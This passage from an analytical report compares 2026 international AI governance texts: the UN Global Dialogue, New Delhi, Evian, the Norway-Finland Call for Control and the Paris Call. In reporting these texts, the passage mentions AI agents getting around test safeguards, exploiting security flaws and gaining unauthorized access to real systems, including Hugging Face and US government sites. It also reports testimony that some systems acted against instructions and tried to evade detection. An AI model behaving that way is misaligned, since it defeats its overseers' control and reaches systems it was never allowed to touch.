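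But the co-chairs listed human rights as an area of convergence even though some delegations had not mentioned them. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements by Japan, Turkey or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and concluded that governments are divided on the need for a rights-based approach. The co-chairs had some justification, because the resolution that created the Dialogue includes human rights. But it also includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight", so they could have used agreed language to give safety a place of its own too.

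It is not known whether López and Tammsaar softened an earlier draft. They had reasons to be careful, because they served a body with 193 member states that was meant to meet again the following year. Britain had chosen its guests and its subject, so it could risk annoying a few of the guests.

People connected with the Dialogue wrote more plainly elsewhere. Rebecca Finlay, who had led one of the Bletchley roundtables, also helped to lead the Geneva session on safe and secure AI. In her Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) wrote that AI risks were "at our front door". On the same day, September 21, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that people might not be able to reliably keep AI agents under control even now. Bengio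 also co-chairs that panel. Its members, like the experts who wrote the safety report, are responsible for the evidence and do not have to speak for the governments taking part.

The co-chairs' summary may matter more than its wording suggests. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, treats it as a guide for the second Dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. There is some precedent for reusing such summaries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, offered the co-chairs' summary of a smaller meeting in July 2025 as material for the Geneva Dialogue.

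López and Tammsaar will not be there to defend their text. The president of the General Assembly appointed two new co-chairs in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The NYU Center expects them to work toward "common understandings" among the members. That will require the governments' agreement, which López and Tammsaar did not need for their text.

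## New Delhi and Evian, 2026: consensus in a very large group and in a very small one

Two meetings in the first half of 2026 produced texts that did need governments' agreement. In February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. In June, France hosted the G7, seven rich democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), at the resort of Evian. The New Delhi group had about twelve times as many countries as the G7. If a small group were enough to make governments speak plainly, the leaders at Evian should have been much blunter about AI than the governments in New Delhi.

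### Washington, London and Beijing on one list

The AI Impact Summit (2026) published its declaration with a numbered list of endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China is number 15, the United Kingdom 85 and the United States 86.

Press reports give other totals because countries kept joining. On February 21, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two organizations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The numbered list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it probably dates from between the two reports.

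On any of these counts, the declaration had far more support than the 2025 Paris statement, which 58 countries backed. It was also the first text in the series since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. Six Bletchley signatories had not backed the Paris statement, and all of them except Turkey endorsed this declaration. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran.

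### A declaration without the word "risk"

The words "risk", "harm", "safety", "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, and the endorsers wrote nothing about weapons, misuse or human control of AI. In Paris, governments had at least named one risk, to the reliability of public information. In New Delhi they came closest to naming one in a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where they noted that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They didn't explain whose security might be threatened, or by what. The remedies they recognized were "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation".

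In most of the other sections, the endorsers describe a benefit of AI and then "take note of" a project that countries are free to ignore. One project would widen access to basic AI resources, another would help countries copy successful uses of AI, and a third would connect scientific institutions. Only the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, has much bearing on safety. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers were plainer about energy. They acknowledged AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", which governments had handled more delicately in Paris.

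The New Delhi declaration contains little of what American officials had reportedly wanted removed from the Paris statement. It drops the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and any mention of the UN, and it addresses the environment only in terms of energy and resources. The endorsers also promised to respect "national sovereignty". A host that wanted the American signature would have had good reason to write such a text, but no draft or witness shows that Washington asked for it. The version in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated February 10 and already labelled "revised". It matches the final wording almost exactly, so any argument over those words had ended more than a week before the governments gathered.

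Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, since the New Delhi declaration is vaguer than the Paris statement on both global governance and national security. The British government may have changed its priorities, or it may have valued good relations with India more than the wording. But the United States also refused in Paris and then signed in New Delhi, so the suspicion that Britain was following the United States looks more plausible than it did in 2025.

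The procedure in New Delhi was closer to optional signature than to a classic consensus meeting. Governments received a finished text and could endorse it or stay out, even after the summit had ended. But if India wanted every major government to endorse the text, the most reluctant ones still had an effective veto until India finalized it.

### How India judged the result

Indian officials measured the declaration mostly by its reach. NewsX reported that Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and pointed to more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. The public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) described a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. The government magazine New India Samachar went further in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), crediting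 India with advancing "AI for All" and celebrating a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI" pledge within 24 hours.

India did well by its own standard. It had set out to discuss access, skills and development, which matter a great deal to countries without frontier developers, and it won the endorsement of two governments that had rejected the previous text. The EU's motives were partly diplomatic. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists a stronger partnership with India among the reasons for endorsing the declaration.

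Outside India, CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* was drier and described the contents as "voluntary principles". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against mixing extreme risks with investment and inclusion at this summit, and the drafters avoided mixing them by leaving extreme risks out. The second International AI Safety Report had come out two weeks before the summit, but the endorsers did not mention it, which gave anyone who wanted a warning reason to be disappointed.

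### Nine statements instead of a communiqué

The G7 is small, but by 2026 its members found it hard to agree on a single text. In late May, a person involved in the negotiations said that governments were not working toward "a comprehensive leaders' declaration", according to Jiji Press' *G7 Seen Skipping Joint Communique at June Summit*. The summit ended on June 17 without one, for the second year in a row. Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026) cites a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo that the organizers chose separate documents to avoid highlighting differences between the United States and its allies. Emmanuel Macron, the host, acknowledged such differences over climate change and the UN, and said he wanted to be "pragmatic" and keep the G7 from turning into a "6+1".

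Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. They covered:

- geopolitical crises
- cancer
- Ebola
- international partnerships
- critical materials
- economic growth
- migrant smuggling
- drug trafficking
- online safety for children

None was about AI as such.

Splitting a communiqué into separate statements makes disagreement harder to see. Readers expect a general communiqué to cover every major subject, so they notice when one is missing. With separate statements, the organizers can leave out a contested subject by not writing a statement on it. G7 environment ministers had done this in April, when they adopted seven declarations but kept climate change off the agenda to avoid friction with Washington, as Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Adopt Environmental Declarations, Sidestep Climate* (2026) reported. The United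 States therefore had no climate paragraph to object to.

### Three sentences on frontier models

The G7 leaders mentioned frontier AI in three sentences of their statement on economic growth. Citing "the rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks". The ministers and governors are to consult financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, and consider productivity and jobs. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and identify best practices, and they encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement.

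This is more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, because the leaders named frontier models and gave particular officials tasks. But the risks they had in mind were mostly to finance, employment and computer security, and they mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Central bankers are well placed to advise on an AI attack on the banking system but have little to offer on a model that evades human oversight.

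The leaders also used weak verbs. They asked officials only to "discuss" the effects of frontier AI, and they set no deadline and requested no report. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by techpartner.news, described the task more strongly, as "assessing" those effects. The leaders used firmer language elsewhere in the same statement, where they called on the International Monetary Fund and the OECD to "monitor and report on" how major economies' policies contribute to global imbalances.

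The G7 had said little about frontier safety the year before either. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that leaders in Kananaskis, Canada, had concentrated on growth and adoption. The group already had its own program to build on, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which leading companies report on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it at Evian, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

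The need for unanimity did not stop the same seven leaders from being much more direct about children's safety, where every member already wanted to act. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) reports that they wanted technology companies to verify users' ages and make chatbots safer for minors. Tanner and colleagues add that the leaders committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, also quotes a passage from the leaders' texts supporting "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models.

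### Lunch with twelve companies

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with executives from 12 AI and software companies. It lasted about 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) found only one earlier G7 summit, in 2011, at which leaders held a formal session with business executives.

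Several people at the lunch were more direct than the leaders had been in writing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke of "serious risks posed by frontier AI". The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* cites a source who said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for cooperation against the use of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism, structured access to frontier models, and a trade in chips that excluded China. Even Donald Trump told reporters afterwards that AI is "both great and could be bad" and that "we have to be careful with it", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

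The executives also had a proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which includes these quotations from Hassabis and Altman, called the proposal "obviously self-serving" because a common standard would spare companies from following different rules in each country. It still recommended accepting the proposal if civil society takes part and governments can enforce the result.

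### The "trusted partners" proposal

The allies were more concerned about a US export order than about the wording of a statement. On June 12, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not apply the order selectively on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described this as probably the first export control on particular AI models; earlier controls had covered chips.

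At the opening dinner, delegates discussed with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, an exemption that would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the partners might be countries or companies, and that diplomats expected no statement on the subject. The argument for the scheme was that allies could use the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own computer systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that American and European financial systems were interconnected and that safe access was in both sides' interest.

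European leaders were therefore asking the United States for a favor while negotiating with it. According to The National, they were expected to avoid the dispute between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for trusted status instead. In Underdal's law, the reluctant party can withhold its consent. The United States could also withhold access to a technology the others badly wanted, which gave them another reason not to press it over wording.

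Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It is unclear whether the Evian proposal ever became a formal scheme. It is also unclear whether the allies' lobbying affected the decision, since Anthropic was holding its own talks with the government. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

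### One group, two rules

New Delhi and Evian differed in more than the size of the group. The first declaration was entirely about AI, while the second statement was about the economy, and in the four months between them Anthropic's Mythos models had alarmed governments about cybersecurity. Still, with seven countries instead of almost 90, the wording moved only from "potential security aspects" to "potential risks". The same thing happened in the ten-state example, where the two most powerful states agreed on a text as weak as the one all ten could accept.

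Evian also allows a closer comparison, because Macron gave his own account of the AI discussion the same day. Like a chair's summary, it needed no one else's approval.

| Text | Whose agreement it needed | Frontier AI and its dangers | What is to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | Every government that India hoped to list | Not mentioned | Governments take note of voluntary projects |
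| Evian growth statement | All seven leaders | "Potential risks", with attention to finance, jobs and cybersecurity | Officials hold discussions and share information |
| Macron's closing remarks | Nobody else's | Frontier models in the hands of "authoritarian regimes" or people who threaten cybersecurity or society | Democracies develop common standards, and ministers meet in September |

Macron told reporters that governments "must succeed in better regulating" frontier models. He said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security. The same group had issued the growth statement, but Macron's remarks did not require consensus. They were plainer about misuse than the statement, though they did not mention loss of control either. They also had the usual weakness of a chair's text, because no other leader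 had put their name to them.

It is unclear whether the United States vetoed a stronger paragraph, because no leaked draft shows an AI passage that American diplomats cut. The unanimity rule gave the United States the power to do so, and the reported reason for dropping the communiqué suggests that the organizers were working around American objections. But the administration had just restricted two models because it thought them dangerous, so it may have been willing to describe the danger but not to let other governments help set the rules. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) during the summit expected little American interest in a more inclusive approach to AI, but that is a different subject from catastrophic risk.

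There are less dramatic explanations too. The leaders spent most of their time on Ukraine and Iran, and their staffs had been preparing the texts for months before the order of June 12. France had shown little interest in warnings about catastrophe in 2025. The safest inference is that unanimity among seven lets whichever member is most reluctant about a sentence keep it out, though we can't tell from the rule which member that was.

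### What American participation was worth

A modest text that the United States accepts may do more good than a blunt one that it ignores. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The other six G7 members have no authority over most frontier developers, however blunt a warning they sign. They might reasonably accept a less candid text in exchange for regular contact with the US government, which does have that authority.

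Kirton offers some evidence for this. By his group's count, G7 members have carried out 74% of the commitments on AI and quantum technology that they made at the 2018 and 2025 summits, both of which Trump attended. The American rate was 76%. For the wider set of AI, quantum and digital commitments made in 2025, the average was 91% and the American rate 84%. So the United States seems to keep many of the promises it makes in this forum. But these rates don't show how hard the promises were to keep. Finance ministers who hold one meeting about frontier AI will have done what the Evian leaders asked, and a government can meet every request of this kind without making any model safer.

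The Brookings commentary gives a better precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Those standards became compulsory in practice because countries that ignored them risked being blacklisted in the financial markets. A small group that includes the United States could do something similar for AI, but a G7 without the United States would find that much harder. The executives' proposal gave the leaders at Evian the start of such a plan, but they left it out of all nine of their statements.

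The case for the modest text therefore depends mostly on what happened around it. The summit gave allied leaders time with Lutnick, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies, and it produced a plan for ministers to meet again. This required American attendance but not silence about catastrophic risk. The other six could have accepted the three sentences on frontier models and also published a plainer paragraph under their own names. That would have been the "6+1" that Macron wanted to avoid. The six also had reason to be cautious because a decision on access to American models was still pending.

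## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026: a text left open for signature

Three months after Evian, a group of governments published a warning about frontier AI without waiting for the United States. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on September 21, 2026, at the start of the week when national leaders gather for the UN General Assembly. The text was final, but other leaders could still sign it. Of the G7 countries, only Canada and Germany signed at the launch.

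### Less than a week of preparation in public view

Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that by September 16 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting other leaders. The heads of America's largest AI companies had recently warned about developments in their own firms. In response, Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and more than 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow down.

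Støre recruited at least one signatory by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on the French islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland.

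The work may have begun before Støre mentioned it in public, but it probably still took much less time than the two months Britain spent preparing for Bletchley. No earlier draft has surfaced, so it is unclear whether any leader asked for softer wording. In the announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, simply encouraged other countries to join. The open list had a practical advantage, because a government that needed more than a few days to decide could sign later without the sponsors having to delay the launch or reopen the text.

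In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report that when an interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he granted that the question was fair. He still saw little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research.

### What AI systems had already done

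*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has fewer than 250 words, less than a third as many as the 2025 Paris statement. It begins, as such statements usually do, with both AI's potential and its risks. The leaders then write that they have recently seen AI systems get around the safeguards used in testing, exploit security flaws and gain "unauthorized access to real-world systems".

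In the Call, governments described things that had already happened, which are harder to dismiss as science fiction than the "potential" for harm they had written about at Bletchley. They didn't name a company or an incident, but there was an obvious candidate. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recalls that AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer during a test run by OpenAI. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that, less than a week after the Call's launch, OpenAI confirmed its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US financial markets regulator.

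The leaders then wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This wording is much plainer than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control", and they did not qualify it with "as appropriate". They also passed on a warning from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

The leaders were more cautious about how badly things could go. Their strongest description of the danger is "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The text does not use the words "catastrophic" or "extinction", or mention biological weapons or self-improving AI. It does not ask anyone to pause or slow down, although Støre said separately that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control. The Finnish announcement also cited the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled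 AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity. Støre and Stubb therefore knew of stronger language but published a text without it. They may have wanted more signatures, or thought that recent events were alarming enough.

Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, then, the Call is more direct about what AI systems do and more reticent about the worst outcome.

### Three requests

The leaders also went further than Bletchley in saying who should do what.

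| Asked of | Request | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and qualified outside evaluators who have enough access | Who makes the testing mandatory, and what follows a bad result |
| Governments and regional organizations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Who collects the reports, and by when |
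| UN member states | Explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | Who sets the thresholds, and what states do once they have met |

The word "mandatory" is weaker than it sounds. The leaders asked companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing, but a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a story from the French agency AFP published in The Jakarta Post, described the request as one for "binding safety measures", which is a reasonable guess at what the leaders wanted but goes beyond what they wrote. The demand for outside evaluators is more concrete and goes further than what developers had accepted at Bletchley.

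The third request is the most ambitious but has the weakest verb. UN members are to "explore" an institution, which they could do for years without creating one. Speaking for himself in the Finnish announcement, Stubb was firmer and urged UN members to act so that the world would have such bodies. A summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen took from a Norwegian news agency was stronger still, describing an institution that could summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, states meet when capability thresholds are crossed, but nothing suggests that anyone has to answer for crossing them.

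Even so, the request gives thresholds a purpose they did not have at Seoul, because crossing one would bring governments together. The threshold would still have to be agreed on, and someone would have to measure whether a model had crossed it. The network of AI safety institutes had not yet produced a shared way to measure this for dangerous capabilities.

Poorer countries also had a reason to sign. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and they asked for scientific capacity in all regions. UN delegations had pressed for this in Geneva in July. That the sponsors included it in so short a text suggests they were also writing for countries outside Europe.

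### Twenty countries and less than a tenth of the computing power

Press reports counted 21 or 22 countries, but the official list covers 20. Its 22 names include both the president and the prime minister of Finland, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission.

| Region | Countries at the launch | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |
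| Middle East and Turkey | Bahrain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| Central and Southeast Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
| Oceania | Australia | 1 |

Nobody from Latin America, South Asia or East Asia signed. Von der Leyen's signature covers the Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 national governments signed. It is unclear how many leaders have joined since the launch. The Finnish president's page lists only the 22 launch names, though the office may not have updated it.

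Turkey signed at Bletchley but was missing from both the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. Its foreign minister then signed this much blunter text, so either the two absences did not reflect a lack of interest in AI risk, or Turkey's interest had since grown.

The 20 countries have roughly half a billion people, about 6% of the world's population, or 9% if the whole EU is included. Their share of frontier AI development is harder to measure, but computing power gives a rough idea. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States and China together have about 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. Britain, France, Japan and India have part of the rest. None of these six countries signed, so the signatories' share must be below a tenth. That is smaller than in the made-up example with ten states, where the seven that accepted plain wording hosted 14% of development.

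### Six governments that did not sign

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main non-signatories. None is known to have published a reason for not signing, but some of their statements that week help distinguish opponents from governments with other plans.

The United States was opposed. According to Aguirre, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the launch. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said the American answer was no. Støre told the Wall Street Journal he had heard from Trump that only beating China mattered. Washington clearly found the third request, for a new international institution, unacceptable, whatever it thought of the other two.

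The Irish Times reported that China, by contrast, was "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN, where the Call's signatories wanted to explore setting up an institution. It isn't known whether Norway and Finland asked China to sign. Zeff and colleagues described the effort as the work of a club of Western leaders. That description leaves out Kenya, Kazakhstan and several other signatories, but Chinese officials may have seen the effort the same way.

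France and Britain look more like competitors than opponents, and each may have preferred to lead its own effort. Macron had been discussing AI rules with Carney, and his government had arranged a Security Council meeting on the subject for that Wednesday. Andy Burnham had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. In November, Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which does not mention the Call. In it, they agreed to look for ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to reinforce cooperation.

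The positions of Japan and India are harder to interpret. The Japanese prime minister had spoken at Evian of "serious risks posed by frontier AI", almost the wording of the Call, so an objection to its description of the danger seems unlikely. India had built its summit around access and development, and had kept the word "risk" out of that summit's declaration.

### The Security Council meeting of September 23

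France used its September presidency of the Council to call a high-level meeting on AI and international security two days after the launch. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed, in order, the four speakers who would brief members first: Yoshua Bengio, then Sam Altman of OpenAI, then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video link.

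The guests were blunter than the 22 leaders. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio said that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Amodei warned of biological weapons and of AI advancing beyond its developers' ability to control it. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the briefing came amid warnings that AI systems might soon improve themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* also highlighted the fear that AI could escape human control.

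Some of their proposals closely matched the Call. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast systems for reporting incidents. Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an incident, which they would need to do before they could share reports. Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe, a stricter test than anything in the Call. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That would keep the consensus rule by narrowing the subject, much as Britain had narrowed the agenda at Bletchley.

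The governments were further apart. 尚 and 谭 (2026) summarized several positions in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said that people would get AI's full benefits only with regulation. China's ambassador called for solidarity and equal weight for development and security. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The signatories of the Call hadn't asked for a pause, so he was not answering them.

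Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls. Russia held that any international dialogue had to be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Consensus would give every participant, including Russia, the veto that Norway and Finland had avoided.

None of the UN Security Council's five permanent members had signed the Call. Each can veto a resolution, so the Council could create the institution the signatories had in mind only if all five supported it or abstained. The General Assembly could vote to recommend one, but it couldn't make the United States or China accept inspections.

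### The absence of those to be controlled

Critics quickly objected that the United States and China were missing. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) asked whether global rules for frontier AI could be effective without them. Micaelsen had conceded much of this when he said that a few companies in a few countries controlled the research. Norway can ask an American company to admit outside evaluators, but it has no authority over how the company trains its models in the United States.

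The signatories could still have used access to their markets to put pressure on developers. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. A joint threat to do so from the EU, Canada and Australia would matter to an American developer. Carrying it out would also hurt businesses in those countries, which would lose access to the models, and the dispute over Anthropic's models in June had shown how much allied governments wanted that access. The Call did not mention market access, so companies had no new reason to comply.

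The Future of Life Institute responded more warmly to the text itself than it had to the Paris statement. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, called the leaders' request for an international institution one of several "excellent first steps". But he also wanted binding oversight, an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement, and investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. That investment is a more practical answer to the two countries' absence than another appeal. He overstated the novelty when he wrote that heads of state were recognizing "for the first time" that companies could not manage the risks alone, since Britain had said much the same in 2023.

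The critics' best evidence was the companies' own conduct. At the UN, Altman and Amodei had called for international cooperation. Six days later, on September 29, executives of the largest AI companies and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The Call had asked for independent evaluators and shared incident reports.

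### What other governments did with it

The Call had some diplomatic effect. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The governments and companies behind the Paris Call cited it in November. On November 23, Barbados hosted a UN special summit on AI safety. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reported that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call. But the ministry described the summit's main message as the need for "human-centric" and well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly. Few governments would object to that message, which is much vaguer than what the 22 leaders had signed in September.

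## Paris, November 2026: governments and companies sign together

Seven weeks after the September launch of the Call for Control, Emmanuel Macron persuaded several AI companies to sign his own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, alongside governments. France had stayed out of the Call for Control, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made that absence its headline. The Paris Call cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork.

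### Fifty people at the Élysée and on screen

The meeting took place on November 9, the first day of the two-day Paris Peace Forum, which Macron also attended, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he was inviting AI researchers, practitioners and industry figures to the presidential palace.

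About 50 people took part in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, among those who joined by video. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, also took part. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the event as a call that Macron chaired.

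Macron wrote on X afterwards that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. But the US government did not sign. Macron also made the first priority sound firmer than it is in the declaration, where developers promise to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate". British officials had similarly made the Bletchley testing deal sound firmer than it was.

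### "Loss of control", with its causes

The declaration, published in full by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is about 900 words long, more than three times the length of the Call for Control. In its mild opening, the signatories say their ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and they mention innovation or adoption in four of the first eight sentences.

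The plainest wording is in the first commitment, where the signatories name two dangers that a common evaluation system should focus on. One is misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Governments had not put it so directly in any earlier text they signed in this series. At Bletchley they wrote of "unintended issues of control", and in September the 22 leaders insisted on human control without explaining why people might lose it. The Paris signatories gave two reasons, both about the models themselves, and didn't soften them with "may" or "potential". This was quite a change for France, whose summit organizers had treated catastrophic risk as speculative in 2025.

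The signatories were less direct about how much harm might follow. They wrote of "large-scale damages", "cascading systemic risks" and "serious harm", but did not use the words "catastrophic" or "extinction". They also did not mention the recent break-ins by AI agents that the September leaders had alluded to. Their closest reference was a promise about sharing information on "AI control incidents", so they at least treated such incidents as something to prepare for.

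The signatories cite as precedents the Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments from Seoul, the Evian meeting, the Security Council session of September 23 and the Call for Control. They do not cite the Paris statement of February 2025, although the same president hosted that meeting and this one. That statement contained hardly anything about frontier models for them to build on.

### The three commitments

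The first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. The signatories see a role for the network of AI safety institutes in making results easier to compare. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Publishing these findings would go further than the network's joint texts, which cover methods but contain no findings about what any model can do.

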